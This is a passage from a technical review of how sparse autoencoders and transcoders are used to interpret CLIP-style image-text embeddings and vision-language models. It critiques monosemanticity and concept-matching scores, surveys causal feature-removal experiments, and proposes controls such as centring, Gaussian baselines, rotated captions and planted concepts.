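Here $\tilde a_n$ is the rescaled strength on image $n$, and $s_{nm}$ is the cosine similarity of images $n$ and $m$ according to a separate image encoder, DINOv2. Suppose three images have strengths of 1, 0.5 and 0.1. The first two have a similarity of 0.8, and the third has a similarity of 0.1 with the first and 0.2 with the second. The pair weights are 0.5, 0.1 and 0.05, and the score is about 0.65.

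In a survey with 71 participants and 1,000 questions, people saw two sets of images and chose the one that seemed more focused on a single thing. Their choices agreed with the score 82.8% of the time. Agreement was 56.6% when the two sets' scores differed by less than 0.1 and 100% when they differed by more than 0.8. The score is therefore a good measure of whether images look alike to people. The survey did not test whether CLIP represents what the images have in common as a unit.

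Pach and colleagues mainly compare autoencoder features with the model's original neurons, the individual numbers in its vectors. In CLIP's final layer, the best neuron scored 0.01. The best BatchTopK feature scored 0.57 in a dictionary of the same size and 1.00 in one 64 times as large.

The formula exaggerates this contrast. A neuron has some value on every image, and if those values follow a bell curve, a typical image has a rescaled strength of about 0.5. Suppose the neuron's 100 strongest images out of 50,000 are all nearly identical pictures of koalas. They form about 5,000 pairs, but the other billion or so pairs, each with a weight of around 0.25, far outweigh them. The score would therefore be close to the average similarity of arbitrary images. Most autoencoder features have a strength of exactly zero on most images, so they avoid this problem whatever they mean.

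A score of 1.00 isn't necessarily impressive either. A feature active on only two photographs would get it if they were near-duplicates, and larger dictionaries are more likely to contain such a feature. Over all features, scores rose until the dictionary was four times as large as the original layer, then fell. Stricter sparsity also raised scores but made the dictionary less accurate. $R^2$ was 31% with one active feature and 75% with 50.

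### Matching features to human labels

In *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026) tested this score against random controls. They trained four types of autoencoder on CLIP and DINOv2 vectors of images from COCO and from CUB, a collection of bird photographs with labels for 312 attributes such as "striped breast". They compared the results with those from an untrained autoencoder and from random activity unrelated to the images.

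The average monosemanticity score hardly changed between the three. For random activity, the score is the average similarity of arbitrary images, so the average trained feature can't have been far above that level. Klotz and colleagues concede that the score was not meant for judging a whole autoencoder, but Pach and colleagues recommend averaging it over a layer for an overall assessment. The choice of images may explain some of the weak result, because in a collection of only birds, even unrelated features get images that look alike. Pach and colleagues used ImageNet, whose categories are much more varied.

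Klotz and colleagues' own score asks whether features are active on the images that people gave a particular label. Suppose 160 photographs show horses, and a feature is active on 100 photographs, 80 of them with horses. Its precision is 0.8, because 80% of its photographs are correct, and its recall is 0.5, because it finds half the horses. The F1 score, which combines the two, is

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times 0.8 \times 0.5}{0.8 + 0.5} \approx 0.62$$

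If another feature is active on 60 of the missing horses and nothing else, the pair scores 0.875. Klotz and colleagues therefore let up to three features represent one label, which raised the scores for every type of autoencoder. Trained autoencoders scored clearly higher than both random controls. The untrained autoencoder's score also rose steadily with dictionary size, because more features mean more accidental matches. Klotz and colleagues therefore subtract that score before comparing dictionaries of different sizes.

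A feature can match a concept well because it responds to things that usually appear with that concept. One feature matched to "sports ball" was most active on four pictures of tennis, one of which had no visible ball. To catch such cases, Klotz and colleagues used an image generator to make pairs of pictures that differ in one thing. They made 2,933 pairs of bird pictures that differ in one attribute, and 2,534 pairs by removing one kind of object from a COCO picture. If the "sports ball" feature stays active after the ball is removed, it was responding to something else.

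The bird test adds two numbers: how much more often the new attribute's features switch on than off, and how much more often the old attribute's features switch off than on. If the new attribute's features switch on in 60% of pairs and off in 10%, and the old attribute's features switch off in 50% and on in 10%, the score is $0.5 + 0.4 = 0.9$. Both random controls scored close to zero, and this score separated learned features from random ones more clearly than any other score did.

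Even when an attribute was supposed to stay the same, the feature matched to it switched on or off in 21% of cases for birds and 12% for COCO. The generator may have caused some of these switches, since reviewers in a blind recheck rejected about 11% of the bird pairs that an automatic filter had passed.

Larger dictionaries often matched the labels better but responded less well to the edits. For CLIP and COCO, BatchTopK responded best with about 512 to 1,024 features and less well with more. Papadimitriou and colleagues used 4,096, but their dictionary also had to cover captions, so the sizes aren't directly comparable. In every case, ordinary classifiers trained on the original vectors predicted the labels much better than the features did, so the features capture only part of what the vectors contain about these attributes.

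The random controls in this study are also fairly easy to beat, because neither has a trained encoder. Both of Klotz and colleagues' tests measure only whether features are active, so an autoencoder with a trained encoder and random directions, like Korznikov and colleagues' frozen-decoder version, might pass them too.

### Scores that disagree with one another

If the scores all measured interpretability, they should at least rank autoencoders similarly. *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues, 2026) compared these scores on 27 combinations of autoencoder, image encoder and dataset. The image encoders included SigLIP, and the autoencoders worked on vectors for small patches of each image.

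They also adapted the interpretability score from language models. One model captions each part of an image. Another describes a feature based on the captions and the feature's activity, then uses that description to predict how strongly the feature activates on new images. The score is the correlation between predicted and actual activation strengths. Shuffling the captions reduced the score from 0.35 to about zero, so it does depend on the content of the image.

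Every autoencoder had an $R^2$ of at least 0.89, but the interpretability scores ranged from 0.02 to 0.43 and the monosemanticity scores from 0.0004 to 0.106. These two scores did not correlate. The autoencoder with the highest interpretability score had a monosemanticity score of 0.001, and the one with the highest monosemanticity score had an interpretability score of 0.16.

The matching-pursuit autoencoders are the fairer example of high accuracy with poor interpretability. They had less than 1% of their features active at once and still reached an $R^2$ of 0.89 to 0.99, with interpretability scores between 0.28 and 0.43. The combination is less surprising in the ReLU and TopK versions because they were hardly sparse. The ReLU versions had about half of their features active at once, and the TopK versions about a fifth.

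Poor captions may also explain a low interpretability score. The captioning model saw one-sixteenth of an image at a time and was instructed to describe only textures, shapes and colours, so it could easily miss what the whole picture showed. The human check, with 16 participants and two features, is too small to settle this. Over 14 images, the correlation between human and automatic scores was 0.62, with a confidence interval from 0.13 to 0.87. Unlike Klotz and colleagues, Chiaburu and colleagues did not compare features with existing human labels.

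### What a high score supports

A high $R^2$ isn't evidence that the individual features are right, because BatchTopK explained two-thirds of the variance in artificial data while recovering almost none of the true features.

A high score for interpretability or for matching human labels supports a claim about when a feature is active. If a feature labeled "surfboard" scores well, one can use it to find pictures of surfboards. But the label doesn't describe the feature's direction, so it can't show that a bridge between two features reflects how CLIP relates pictures to words. The tests on vision models also used only images, so even a perfect score for an image feature wouldn't show whether its partner among the text features has the same meaning.

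The edited pictures provide stronger evidence, because a feature that switches off when the surfboard is removed is probably not just responding to the beach. But removing the surfboard changes the embedding from any encoder that registers surfboards, and an autoencoder can detect that change whether or not the model itself uses the feature's direction.

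## Do the features take part in what the model computes?

A feature can be active on every picture of a surfboard even if nothing in the model depends on it. To find out whether anything does, researchers change the feature and measure what happens to the output. Changing features in a finished CLIP or SigLIP embedding is easy but reveals little, because the model does almost no computation after producing the embedding. Experiments inside the image encoder are more informative, as are experiments on generative models, which feed image vectors into a language model.

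### The only place where image and text meet

The two networks of a dual encoder exchange no information while they run. A photograph gets the same embedding whether it is later compared with "a surfboard", "a dog" or no caption at all. The two embeddings are combined only in the final dot product. A bridge between an image feature and a caption feature is therefore one part of the sum that makes up this product, not a channel that carries information between the networks.

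Removing a feature of strength $z$ and direction $d$ from an image embedding $x$ lowers its inner product with a text embedding $y$ by exactly $z(d \cdot y)$, however $x$ was produced. Anyone could therefore run this experiment on stored embeddings, without the networks, and get the same result. It shows which directions affect the inner product, but not how either network computed its embedding.

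CLIP also rescales embeddings to length one, and removing a feature changes the length. If $x$ and $d$ start with length one, the new cosine is

$$\frac{x \cdot y - z\,(d \cdot y)}{\sqrt{1 - 2z\,(d \cdot x) + z^2}}$$

For a single image, the denominator is the same for every caption, so rescaling doesn't affect which caption ranks first. In a search for images, each image has its own denominator, and removing a feature can raise an image's cosine with the caption even if the feature adds to their inner product. Take a feature with $z = 0.5$, $d \cdot x = 0.6$ and $d \cdot y = 0.05$, in an image whose cosine with the caption is 0.25. Removing the feature lowers the inner product by 0.025, but it also shortens the embedding to 0.81, so the cosine rises to 0.28. Features that supply the centre of the image cloud could easily behave like this.

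In classification, each category's text embedding is a fixed direction, and a feature affects the result only if it fits some categories better than others. *Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models* (Morelli, Uselis and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a fire truck that CLIP mistakes for a pickup truck. A "red paint" feature fits both categories, so it does little to separate them, while a "ladder" feature favours the fire truck.

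They also found that a model can do the same task without keeping the same features. After ordinary fine-tuning on ImageNet, only 19% of the original features remained in use, and the old dictionary's $R^2$ was −0.28, worse than predicting the average embedding every time. The 19% is hard to interpret as a loss of concepts because the dictionary fitted so poorly. The result was clearer when they penalised changes to the embeddings. The dictionary then fitted almost as well as before, but the overlap in features was still only 67%. Small shifts in an embedding can evidently change which features an autoencoder selects.

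### Which features the score depends on

Dreyer, Hufe and colleagues (2025), in *From What to How*, moved one step back from the finished embedding. They trained TopK autoencoders, with 30,000 features and 64 active at a time, on the vector that leaves the last layer of CLIP's image encoder. Only a rescaling and a linear map separate this vector from the embedding. To estimate a feature's effect on an image–text score $s$, they multiplied its strength by the slope of the score:

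$$R = s - s\big|_{z=0} \approx z\,\frac{\partial s}{\partial z}$$

For an autoencoder on finished embeddings of length one, the right-hand side equals $z\,(d \cdot y - (x \cdot y)(d \cdot x))$. The second term corrects for the change in length. In the example above, the estimate is −0.05 and the true effect is −0.03, so the approximation has the right sign but is too large in magnitude.

Dreyer and colleagues checked their estimates on 5,000 ImageNet photographs by removing features one at a time, starting with the highest-ranked. The match with the correct category name fell much faster than when they removed active features in random order (the area under the curve of remaining scores was about 17, compared with about 25). This confirms that the estimates predict the effect of removal, but it is weaker evidence about the features themselves, because the steps after the edit are so simple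 that a good approximation should work for almost any dictionary.

A case study on skin cancer is more persuasive because it tested a prediction on altered photographs. Dreyer and colleagues trained a simple classifier on embeddings from a CLIP model for skin images, and found that features for a red or pink background counted as evidence against melanoma. When they added red to the photographs, accuracy on melanomas fell from 80.5% to 59.9%, while accuracy on other lesions rose from 68.1% to 82.8%. After they retrained the classifier with random variation along the red feature's direction, adding red lowered melanoma accuracy by only about 5 points.

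The features had exposed a real weakness. But the classifier, not CLIP's text encoder, had learned to treat red as a sign of a harmless lesion. The experiment also doesn't show how the image encoder detects red. Dreyer and colleagues acknowledge that analyzing the last layer may miss what happens in earlier layers.

### Changing features inside the image encoder

Researchers found meaningful units inside CLIP before they used sparse autoencoders to look for them. In *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (2021), Goh and colleagues described single neurons in the image encoder that respond to a subject in photographs, drawings and pictures of its written name. Since all three are images, these neurons show that the image encoder learned to read, but not that it shares units with the text encoder, which is a separate network. Because CLIP can read, writing the word "tiger" across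 a picture of something else can make the model classify it as a tiger.

In *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders*, Joseph, Suresh and colleagues (2025) tested features inside CLIP ViT-B/32 using pictures with misleading words on them, which the model can misclassify. They found features in the last layer that were more active when such a word was present, then added others with similar directions, for a total of 495 of the 49,152 features. Setting all 495 to zero raised accuracy on misleading pictures from 0.54 to 0.79 in one test collection, and by 0.04 and 0.06 in two others. Ordinary ImageNet accuracy fell by only 0.7 percentage points.

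The effect is large and specific, so these directions carry much of the information CLIP extracts from an image. But the effect comes from removing 495 features together, so it is stronger evidence about a region of the embedding space than about any single feature.

The effects in earlier layers were smaller. CLIP is less accurate at classifying the gender of people in celebrity photographs when hair colour is misleading. Removing features for blond hair in layer 7 or 8 raised accuracy in the worst-affected group from 77.8% to 81.1%, but removing neurons chosen in the same way had no such benefit. All the reported percentages for this group are multiples of 1/180, so it may contain only 180 photographs, in which case the gain is six photographs. In a similar test with birds on misleading backgrounds, accuracy in the worst group rose from 22.4% to 24.6% at layer 2 and didn't change at seven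 of the twelve layers. Joseph and colleagues report only the best autoencoder for each layer and task, which may overstate the smaller gains.

They also measured how precisely a feature can steer the output. They set each feature to a high strength across the whole image and recorded how CLIP's probabilities shifted over a vocabulary of 5,000 words. A feature scores about 1 if it moves all the probability to one word, and about 0.1 if it spreads the probability evenly over ten. Of 12,000 features in the last layer, 1,322 scored above 0.1. About 100 scored close to 1, including one for "dragon".

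At that strength, the added direction far outweighs the rest of the vector, and hardly any computation follows the last layer, so the test at that layer mostly measures which words lie closest to the feature's direction. Random directions would also lie closer to some words than to others, but the test compared features with neurons instead. Using a quarter of each set, features reached about 550 words and neurons about 50. But a quarter of the set was more than 12,000 features, compared with only 192 of the layer's 768 neurons. Neurons therefore reached more words per direction, and features reached more in total because there were more of them.

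Stevens, Chao and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Scientifically Rigorous Interpretation of Vision Models*, designed their edits to avoid a common flaw. If researchers replace a vector $x$ with its reconstruction $\hat x$ and remove a feature at the same time, the output may change because of the reconstruction error. They therefore add the error back. When a feature's strength changes from $z$ to $z'$, the edited vector is

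$$x' = (x - \hat x) + \hat x' = x + (z' - z)\,d$$

so it differs from the original only along the chosen direction.

In one example, lowering a "blue feathers" feature in CLIP changed a classifier's answer from blue jay to Clark's nutcracker, a similar bird without the blue. In DINOv2, the image encoder trained without text, suppressing a "sand" feature changed the labels of sandy areas to "earth" and "water" and left the other labels almost unchanged. These effects are as specific as one would hope, but the examples were selected, and Stevens and colleagues don't report how often such edits succeed. They also measured the results with classifiers they had trained themselves, so the edits show that a classifier can use the information, but not that CLIP's own matching of images and text depends on it.

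Researchers can also use a language model to explain what a feature does. In *Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering*, Ferrando, Lopez-Cuena and colleagues (2026) gave a generative model a blank white image, added one feature's direction inside the image encoder, and prompted the model to describe the image. The usual method is to show a model the photographs that activate the feature most and prompt it to describe what they have in common. To compare the two methods, the researchers used an image generator to make pictures from each explanation and checked whether these activated the feature more than random photographs did.

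| Source of the explanation | Gemma 3 | InternVL3 |
|---|---|---|
| Direction added to a blank image | 68% | 66% |
| Most activating photographs | 72–79% | 77–78% |
| Both together | 79–84% | 82–83% |

*Share of comparisons in which the generated picture activated the feature more; 50% is chance. Ranges cover two ways of marking where the feature is active.*

Steering alone gave less accurate explanations than the usual method, but adding it to that method improved the explanations. It also avoided some mistakes. For one feature, the photographs suggested a bird on a branch, while steering produced a description of dense, thin branches with berries.

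Random directions and randomly swapped features did much worse, which is the more important result for causal claims. Unlike most interpretability scores, this test depends on the direction itself, because the language model receives nothing else. Gemma 3's image encoder is a version of SigLIP that was kept frozen while the language model learned to use it, so at least some directions in a contrastively trained encoder have effects that a language model can describe. However, a blank image with one feature added everywhere is an unnatural input, and the encoder may process real photographs differently.

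### A CLIP model trained to be sparse

Qin, Venhoff and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse CLIP*, trained a model whose embeddings are already sparse, so it needs no autoencoder. They added a ReLU to CLIP, which sets negative outputs to zero, and gave the embedding 72 times as many dimensions, 55,296 in all. In the main model, about 365 of these are active for a given input. Each dimension is a feature, and most features are active for both images and text, as measured by the modality score of Papadimitriou and colleagues.

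The average accuracy on six classification tests was 75.6%, slightly above the 75.1% of an ordinary CLIP model trained for comparison. Retrieval on COCO was worse. The correct image ranked first for 43.7% of captions, compared with 45.5% for the ordinary model, and a correct caption ranked first for 59.9% of images, compared with 62.7%. The wider output adds 14% to the image encoder's parameters, which may explain some of the gain in classification.

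The sharing follows almost directly from the design. If $u$ and $v$ are the sparse embeddings of an image and its caption, their inner product is

$$u \cdot v = \sum_i u_i v_i, \qquad u_i \ge 0,\ v_i \ge 0$$

A pair with no active feature in common scores zero, the lowest score possible. The loss requires matched pairs to score higher than mismatched ones, so matched pairs must have active features in common. This would explain why Qin and colleagues found mostly shared features after only 1% of training.

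In ordinary CLIP, by contrast, the whole inner product can come from bridges between different features. Ordinary CLIP also has no preferred axes, because rotating all the embeddings together leaves every score unchanged ($(Rx)\cdot(Ry) = x \cdot y$ for any rotation $R$). In Sparse CLIP, a rotation would usually give the vectors negative entries, which the model's ReLU doesn't allow.

Sparse CLIP therefore shows that a model can match images with text using a sparse, shared code and lose little accuracy, so the task doesn't require separate features for each modality. But ordinary CLIP was trained without these constraints and could have learned a different solution. Qin and colleagues say that insights from their models don't transfer directly to existing CLIP models.

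There is good evidence that Sparse CLIP's shared features mean the same thing in images and text. Qin and colleagues connected a sparser version of the model to a language model and asked for the main subject of each of 50,000 ImageNet photographs. They used the text encoder to find the features most active for the correct label, set these to zero in the image's code, and then boosted the features for another label chosen at random. The answers moved away from the correct label and towards the other one. Features chosen using text therefore had the expected effect when changed in an image. Large boosts to many features at once made the language model's answers break down, so the edits worked best with one or two features.

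### Do images and words activate the same features in a generative model?

In generative models such as LLaVA and Gemma 3, image and text can interact inside the language model. An image encoder turns the picture into a sequence of vectors, and a connector maps these into the space the language model uses for words. The language model then processes the image and word vectors together, layer by layer, and the word positions can draw on the image positions. A feature in these layers could therefore carry information from the picture to the answer, which cannot happen between CLIP's separate image and text encoders.

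Rajaram, Schwettmann and colleagues (2025), in *Line of Sight*, trained autoencoders on LLaVA-NeXT and found that the model represented images and text largely separately, with more sharing in deeper layers. They also changed the model's output by editing specific image features. *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models* (2025) studied the older LLaVA 1.5. For most of the ImageNet categories it examined, the 1% of features most active for pictures of the category overlapped with the 1% most active for text about it.

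The paper calls this result preliminary, and it lacks an important comparison between pictures of one category and text about another. Two unrelated sets of this size would share about 1% of their features by chance, but features that are active on nearly every input would appear in both sets whatever the category. The missing comparison would show how much of the overlap is specific to the category. Even a category-specific overlap would not show what the features do. A recent survey, *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), points out that features can share a label but differ in direction or causal role.

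Other researchers build the sharing in. In *Reducing Hallucinations in Multimodal LLMs with Modality-Aware Sparse Autoencoders*, Liang, Hartvigsen and colleagues (2026) divide the dictionary into features for images only, text only and both. An extra loss makes the shared features respond alike to an image and its text. They then score an answer by the fraction of its shared features that the image also activates:

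$$\text{grounding} = \frac{|S_V \cap S_T|}{|S_T|}$$

Here $S_V$ is the set of shared features active on the image and $S_T$ is the set active on the answer. If an answer activates 40 shared features and the image activates 30 of those, the score is 0.75.

They used this score to choose the better of two answers when training three models to avoid describing things that aren't in the picture. The trained models made fewer such errors than models trained on the choices of a language-model judge. Such judges are easily swayed by style. Adding phrases such as "appears to be" without changing the content raised three judges' scores by 0.17 to 0.20 points. The features are therefore useful for detecting unsupported answers, but this doesn't show whether the original model used them to produce its answers, because the training needs only a reliable signal for choosing between answers.

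### Tracing a path from picture to answer

A sparse autoencoder describes the state of a layer. A transcoder is a similar small network that learns to imitate a step of the computation instead. It receives the input to a layer's MLP, the part that processes each position separately, and learns to predict the output. Yang, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Circuit Tracing in Vision–Language Models*, trained one for each of the 34 layers of Gemma 3's language model and used them to trace how features influence one another. The influence of a source feature $s$ on a later feature $t$ is

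$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t}$$

where $a_s$ is the source's strength and $w_{s \to t}$ is the effect of one unit of it on the target. To make the effects add up, the method holds fixed which positions draw on which, so each map applies to one picture and one prompt.

Yang and colleagues found that features combining visual content with word meaning appeared only from about layer 20. Features in earlier layers mostly belonged to one modality. Rajaram and colleagues similarly found that sharing increased in deeper layers of another model.

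They also tested a path by intervention. They gave the model a picture of Mars and the words "This is the planet", suppressed the Mars features in the middle layers, and switched on the features they had found with a picture of Earth. The later features and the final answer changed to Earth. Because the edit came many layers before the output and changed the intermediate steps as predicted, this result comes closer to showing how a model reaches its answer than any measurement of finished CLIP embeddings.

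The evidence is still limited. The researchers grouped the features by hand and judged the results by inspection. They also ran the edits on a copy of Gemma in which transcoders replaced the MLPs, so the original model might use a different path.

Damianos, Voukoutis and colleagues (2026), in *Transcoders Trace Visual Grounding and Hallucinations in Vision-Language Models*, compared transcoders with autoencoders on the same model. The two were almost equally accurate, leaving 4.9% and 4.8% of the variance unexplained. The researchers used each method to rank the parts of an image by their estimated influence on a word in the caption. Deleting the parts the transcoders ranked highest lowered the word's probability more than deleting those the autoencoders ranked highest. This is another case in which two methods are about equally accurate but differ in how well they identify what the output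 depends on.

As a check, they paired images with questions such as "What is 20 + 30?". Deleting parts of the image then had almost no effect, which they take as a sign that the transcoders respond only to real links between image and text. But if the answer doesn't depend on the image, deleting any part of it should have no effect, whichever method chose the part.

### Removing features from the language model

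In *Multimodal Model Diffing for Feature Discovery and Control*, Batra, Naghashyar and colleagues (2026) ran a larger set of removal experiments on three generative models: LLaVA-MORE, PaliGemma 2 and InternVL3.5. They started with autoencoders trained on the language models before those models had learned to handle images, then continued training the autoencoders on the multimodal versions. They looked for features whose directions had turned the most and that were active on questions about images. They kept those that were more active on questions about spatial relations, such as whether a cup is left of a plate, and that stayed active when the question was worded neutrally.

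To remove a feature with direction $v$, they subtracted its component from every layer:

$$h \leftarrow h - (h \cdot v)\,v$$

They did this only at text positions. The table gives the average change in accuracy for PaliGemma 2, in percentage points, and shows why the choice of features matters.

| Features removed | Spatial questions | General questions |
|---|---|---|
| Random features from the same layers | −0.5 | −0.2 |
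| More active on spatial questions | −15.1 | −25.9 |
| Also changed by multimodal training and active on images | −1.0 | −0.2 |
| Also active with neutral wording | −12.3 | −0.1 |

In the second row, accuracy fell by 15 points on spatial questions and by even more on general questions, so those removals damaged the whole model. Removing features that met all the criteria mainly lowered spatial accuracy. It fell by 10.1 points for LLaVA-MORE and 14.6 for InternVL3.5, again with little change on general questions.

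These averages probably exaggerate the effect of a typical feature. For PaliGemma 2, the 12.3 figure averages ten features, ranked by how much damage their removal did, out of about 1,400 candidates. A test on unsafe requests shows the typical effect better. Removing the strongest feature in each category lowered the rate of unsafe answers by 18 to 28 points, while the average reduction across all 1,061 candidates was 9.7 points. Some removals made the model produce nonsense instead of a refusal, and the researchers had to filter those out.

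Selection also complicates a comparison with an earlier version of PaliGemma 2, from before its final training on instructions. Removing the same ten features from that version lowered spatial accuracy by only 3.2 points on average. Batra and colleagues conclude that the later training strengthened the features' role. That may be right, but features picked for a large effect in one model will tend to have a smaller effect in another. Selection is harder to invoke for the most striking case, a feature for "right side of", whose effect grew from 2 points to 31.

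The experiments give good evidence that some learned directions affect answers about images. They do not show whether image and text share those directions, because the autoencoders used for the removals were trained on text positions and the edits did not change the image positions. The directions might affect answers only after information about the image has reached the text positions.

Batra and colleagues also trained an ordinary autoencoder from scratch on LLaVA-MORE. Removing its ten top-ranked spatial features had no effect, with an average change of +0.2 points. All ten were in one early layer and were active on every spatial question, so they could hardly distinguish one spatial relation from another. The autoencoder may have learned better features that the ranking missed. Either way, activity on spatial questions was a poor guide to which features the answers depended on.

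## Which tests would tell real multimodal structure from an artefact?

The experiments so far leave three explanations open for the features that autoencoders find in joint embeddings:

- **Shared directions.** A concept has one direction for both images and text. The autoencoder creates the modality split because of the modality gap or its own settings.
- **Two directions.** A concept has related but different directions in images and in text, so the split describes the model correctly.
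- **Statistics alone.** The features mostly reflect the averages and covariances of the embeddings and the autoencoder's training objective. Data with no concepts in it would give similar features.

Different features may have different explanations. "Surfboard" could have one shared direction even if the strongest caption features only mark the centre of the caption cloud. A good test therefore gives a result for each feature, not just one for the whole dictionary.

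The table shows what each explanation predicts for four simple changes to the usual experiment. Centring means subtracting the average image embedding from each image embedding and the average caption embedding from each caption embedding.

| Change | Shared directions | Two directions | Statistics alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centre the embeddings | Most concept features become shared | Concepts keep separate image and text features | The strongest single-modality features disappear, and the rest resemble features from artificial data |
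| Enlarge the dictionary | Shared features persist | Merged features separate into image and text versions | Few features persist |
| Allow more active features | Matched image and text features move closer together | The angle between them stays about the same | Directions keep changing |
| Test on new pairs | An image and its caption activate the same feature | They activate different features, and a matching learned on other pairs predicts which | Agreement is no better than in artificial pairs with the same covariances |

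Centring is the easiest of these changes and should come first, because a constant offset can make a shared dictionary and a split one equally accurate.

### Artificial embeddings without concepts

One can test whether the mean and covariance of the real embeddings are enough to explain a result by drawing artificial embeddings from a Gaussian distribution with the same mean and covariance. The artificial embeddings have no sparse features, so if the same autoencoder gives similar results on both datasets, those results are not evidence of concepts.

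The simplest version uses each modality's own mean and covariance. It is too easy to beat, because the artificial images have no relation to the artificial captions. A stricter version draws each image $x$ together with its caption $y$, using the covariance of the two vectors combined:

$$\begin{pmatrix} \Sigma_{II} & \Sigma_{IT} \\ \Sigma_{TI} & \Sigma_{TT} \end{pmatrix}$$

The block $\Sigma_{IT}$ records how image coordinates vary with caption coordinates across matched pairs. The average dot product of a matched pair is then

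$$\mathbb{E}[x \cdot y] = \mu_I \cdot \mu_T + \mathrm{tr}(\Sigma_{IT})$$

where $\mu_I$ and $\mu_T$ are the two averages and $\mathrm{tr}$ adds up the diagonal entries. This is the same for real and artificial pairs. With exact reconstructions, the whole expression is the total of the raw bridge scores, and $\mathrm{tr}(\Sigma_{IT})$ is the total after subtracting the shuffled-pair baseline. Neither total can therefore distinguish CLIP from a Gaussian with no concepts. A useful comparison would look at whether a few feature pairs account for most of the total, and whether real embeddings need fewer active features. Real embeddings also have length one, so the artificial ones need rescaling, followed by a check that their means and covariances still match.

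Li ran the single-modality version on patch vectors inside two image encoders. In SigLIP, the autoencoders left 9.6% of the variance unexplained with an average of 223 active features, compared with 10.6% and 819 features on artificial vectors with the same covariance. In the smaller DINOv2 setting, they used 76 active features on the real vectors and 376 on the artificial ones. The real vectors have a sparse structure that covariance doesn't explain.

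Nobody seems to have published this control for finished image–text embeddings. A similar result there would be evidence against explaining the features by statistics alone, but it wouldn't show whether concepts have one direction or two. It also wouldn't show that concepts are directions at all, since tight clusters of similar images, which a Gaussian also lacks, could produce the same result.

### Shuffled pairs and rotated captions

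An ordinary autoencoder doesn't use the pairing between images and captions, so shuffling the pairs can't change what it learns. Shuffling is a useful control for methods that do use the pairing, such as alignment losses and matching after training.

One test of an alignment loss is to train the autoencoder with a random caption for each image, then evaluate it on new, correctly paired data. If it still learns many shared features, the loss is probably creating them. If most of them disappear, the embeddings must contain real information about the pairs. That result would count against the explanation that statistics alone produce the shared features, but it wouldn't show whether images and text share one direction for a concept or have a separate direction each.

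When features are matched after training, this check matters most for the rare ones. Suppose an image feature is active on 10 of 100,000 images, and there are 4,096 text features that are equally rare. With shuffled pairs, about four of the text features would still overlap with it on one pair by chance, each with a correlation of about 0.1. Lee and colleagues calculated their correlations on the training pairs, which makes chance matches harder to notice. Matching features on half of the pairs and measuring the correlation on the other half would fix this.

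A stronger control keeps the correct pairs but applies the same random rotation to all the centred caption embeddings. This preserves the distances between captions and the concepts each caption mentions, and removes only the relation between image directions and caption directions. Separate autoencoders should find much the same matches as before, because correlation doesn't depend on direction. But the cosines between matched directions should fall to around zero, mostly between -0.09 and 0.09 in CLIP's 512 dimensions.

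Rotation would be an especially informative test of Dhimoïla and colleagues' aligned autoencoder, because it leaves practically no shared directions to find. If the autoencoder still produced many shared features after rotation, its results on CLIP would be weak evidence for shared directions, but they would be much stronger evidence if it produced few. Neither control appears in the published studies of alignment losses.

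### Untrained encoders

An encoder with random weights has learned nothing about images or captions. Researchers have trained autoencoders on untrained language models, but apparently not on untrained image–text models. To do so, they would put the same photographs and captions through an untrained copy of CLIP and repeat the whole analysis.

The embeddings would need centring and rescaling. Untrained encoders give all inputs nearly the same embedding, so without centring, an autoencoder would mostly learn the constant part.

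If the modality split is equally strong in the untrained copy, it isn't evidence of anything CLIP learned. Matched features are harder to interpret because they can correlate without training. If the untrained encoders had features for black-and-white photographs and for the word "black", the two would correlate simply because people use that word in captions for those photographs. Their directions should still be unrelated, so the test should compare the cosine between matched directions in the trained and untrained models. A much higher cosine in the trained model would show that training brought the directions closer together, but not whether they became identical.

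### Planting concepts in the vectors

Artificial embeddings can also contain known concepts. A realistic design for image embeddings $x$ and caption embeddings $y$ would be

$$x = \mu_I + \sum_i z_i\,\phi_i, \qquad y = \mu_T + \sum_i m_i\, z_i\,\psi_i, \qquad \phi_i \cdot \psi_i = \rho$$

Here $z_i$ is the strength of concept $i$, and $\phi_i$ and $\psi_i$ are its directions in images and in text. $m_i$ is 1 if the caption mentions the concept and 0 otherwise. Images and text share directions when $\rho = 1$. The data should also contain features specific to each modality. Bhalla and colleagues give camera orientation, lighting and the choice between synonyms as examples of variation that isn't part of the shared meaning.

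Dhimoïla et al. and Lee et al. have already run planted tests and got nearly opposite results, but their data and autoencoders differed in too many ways to show why. A single study should use the same autoencoder throughout and vary the offset, $\rho$, how often captions omit concepts, and the number of active features.

The next step would be to see which artificial datasets reproduce the measurements on CLIP. If data with $\rho = 1$, a gap as large as CLIP's and incomplete captions gave image and text directions as far apart as Lee and colleagues found, their measurement would be weak evidence for two directions. If no realistic dataset with $\rho = 1$ produced a similar separation, the case for two directions would be much stronger. This is probably the most informative experiment that doesn't require training a new encoder. It couldn't prove that CLIP works like the best-fitting artificial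 data, because several designs might fit equally well.

### What SynthSAEBench adds

Most planted tests use simple data in which concepts occur independently. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) is a more realistic benchmark with 16,384 features in 768 dimensions, of which about 34 features are active at a time. Some features are far more common than others, and some tend to occur together. 10,880 of them belong to hierarchies like animal, dog and golden retriever, in which a lower-level feature can be active only when the one above it is.

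They trained five types of autoencoder, each with 4,096 features, on 200 million samples each. None recovered the true features perfectly. The best type, Matryoshka, reached an average F1 score of about 0.88 for detecting when a true feature was active, compared with 0.97 for ordinary classifiers trained with the correct labels. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso attribute this to the autoencoders and their training, since the linear representation hypothesis is true of this data by construction. But each autoencoder had room for only a quarter of the true features, and they accept that minimising squared error then favours mixtures of features. The benchmark deliberately includes this difficulty, so the scores don't show how much error would remain in autoencoders with room for all the true features.

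The result for matching pursuit matters most for joint embeddings, because this method produced the dictionaries with the most sharing between images and captions, including the aligned ones of Dhimoïla and colleagues. Matching pursuit explained the most variance but recovered the true features poorly. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso packed the features into fewer dimensions, its explained variance rose while its recovery fell. They conclude that it uses accidental overlaps between directions to improve the reconstruction. Accurate reconstruction by these dictionaries is therefore weak evidence that their features are correct.

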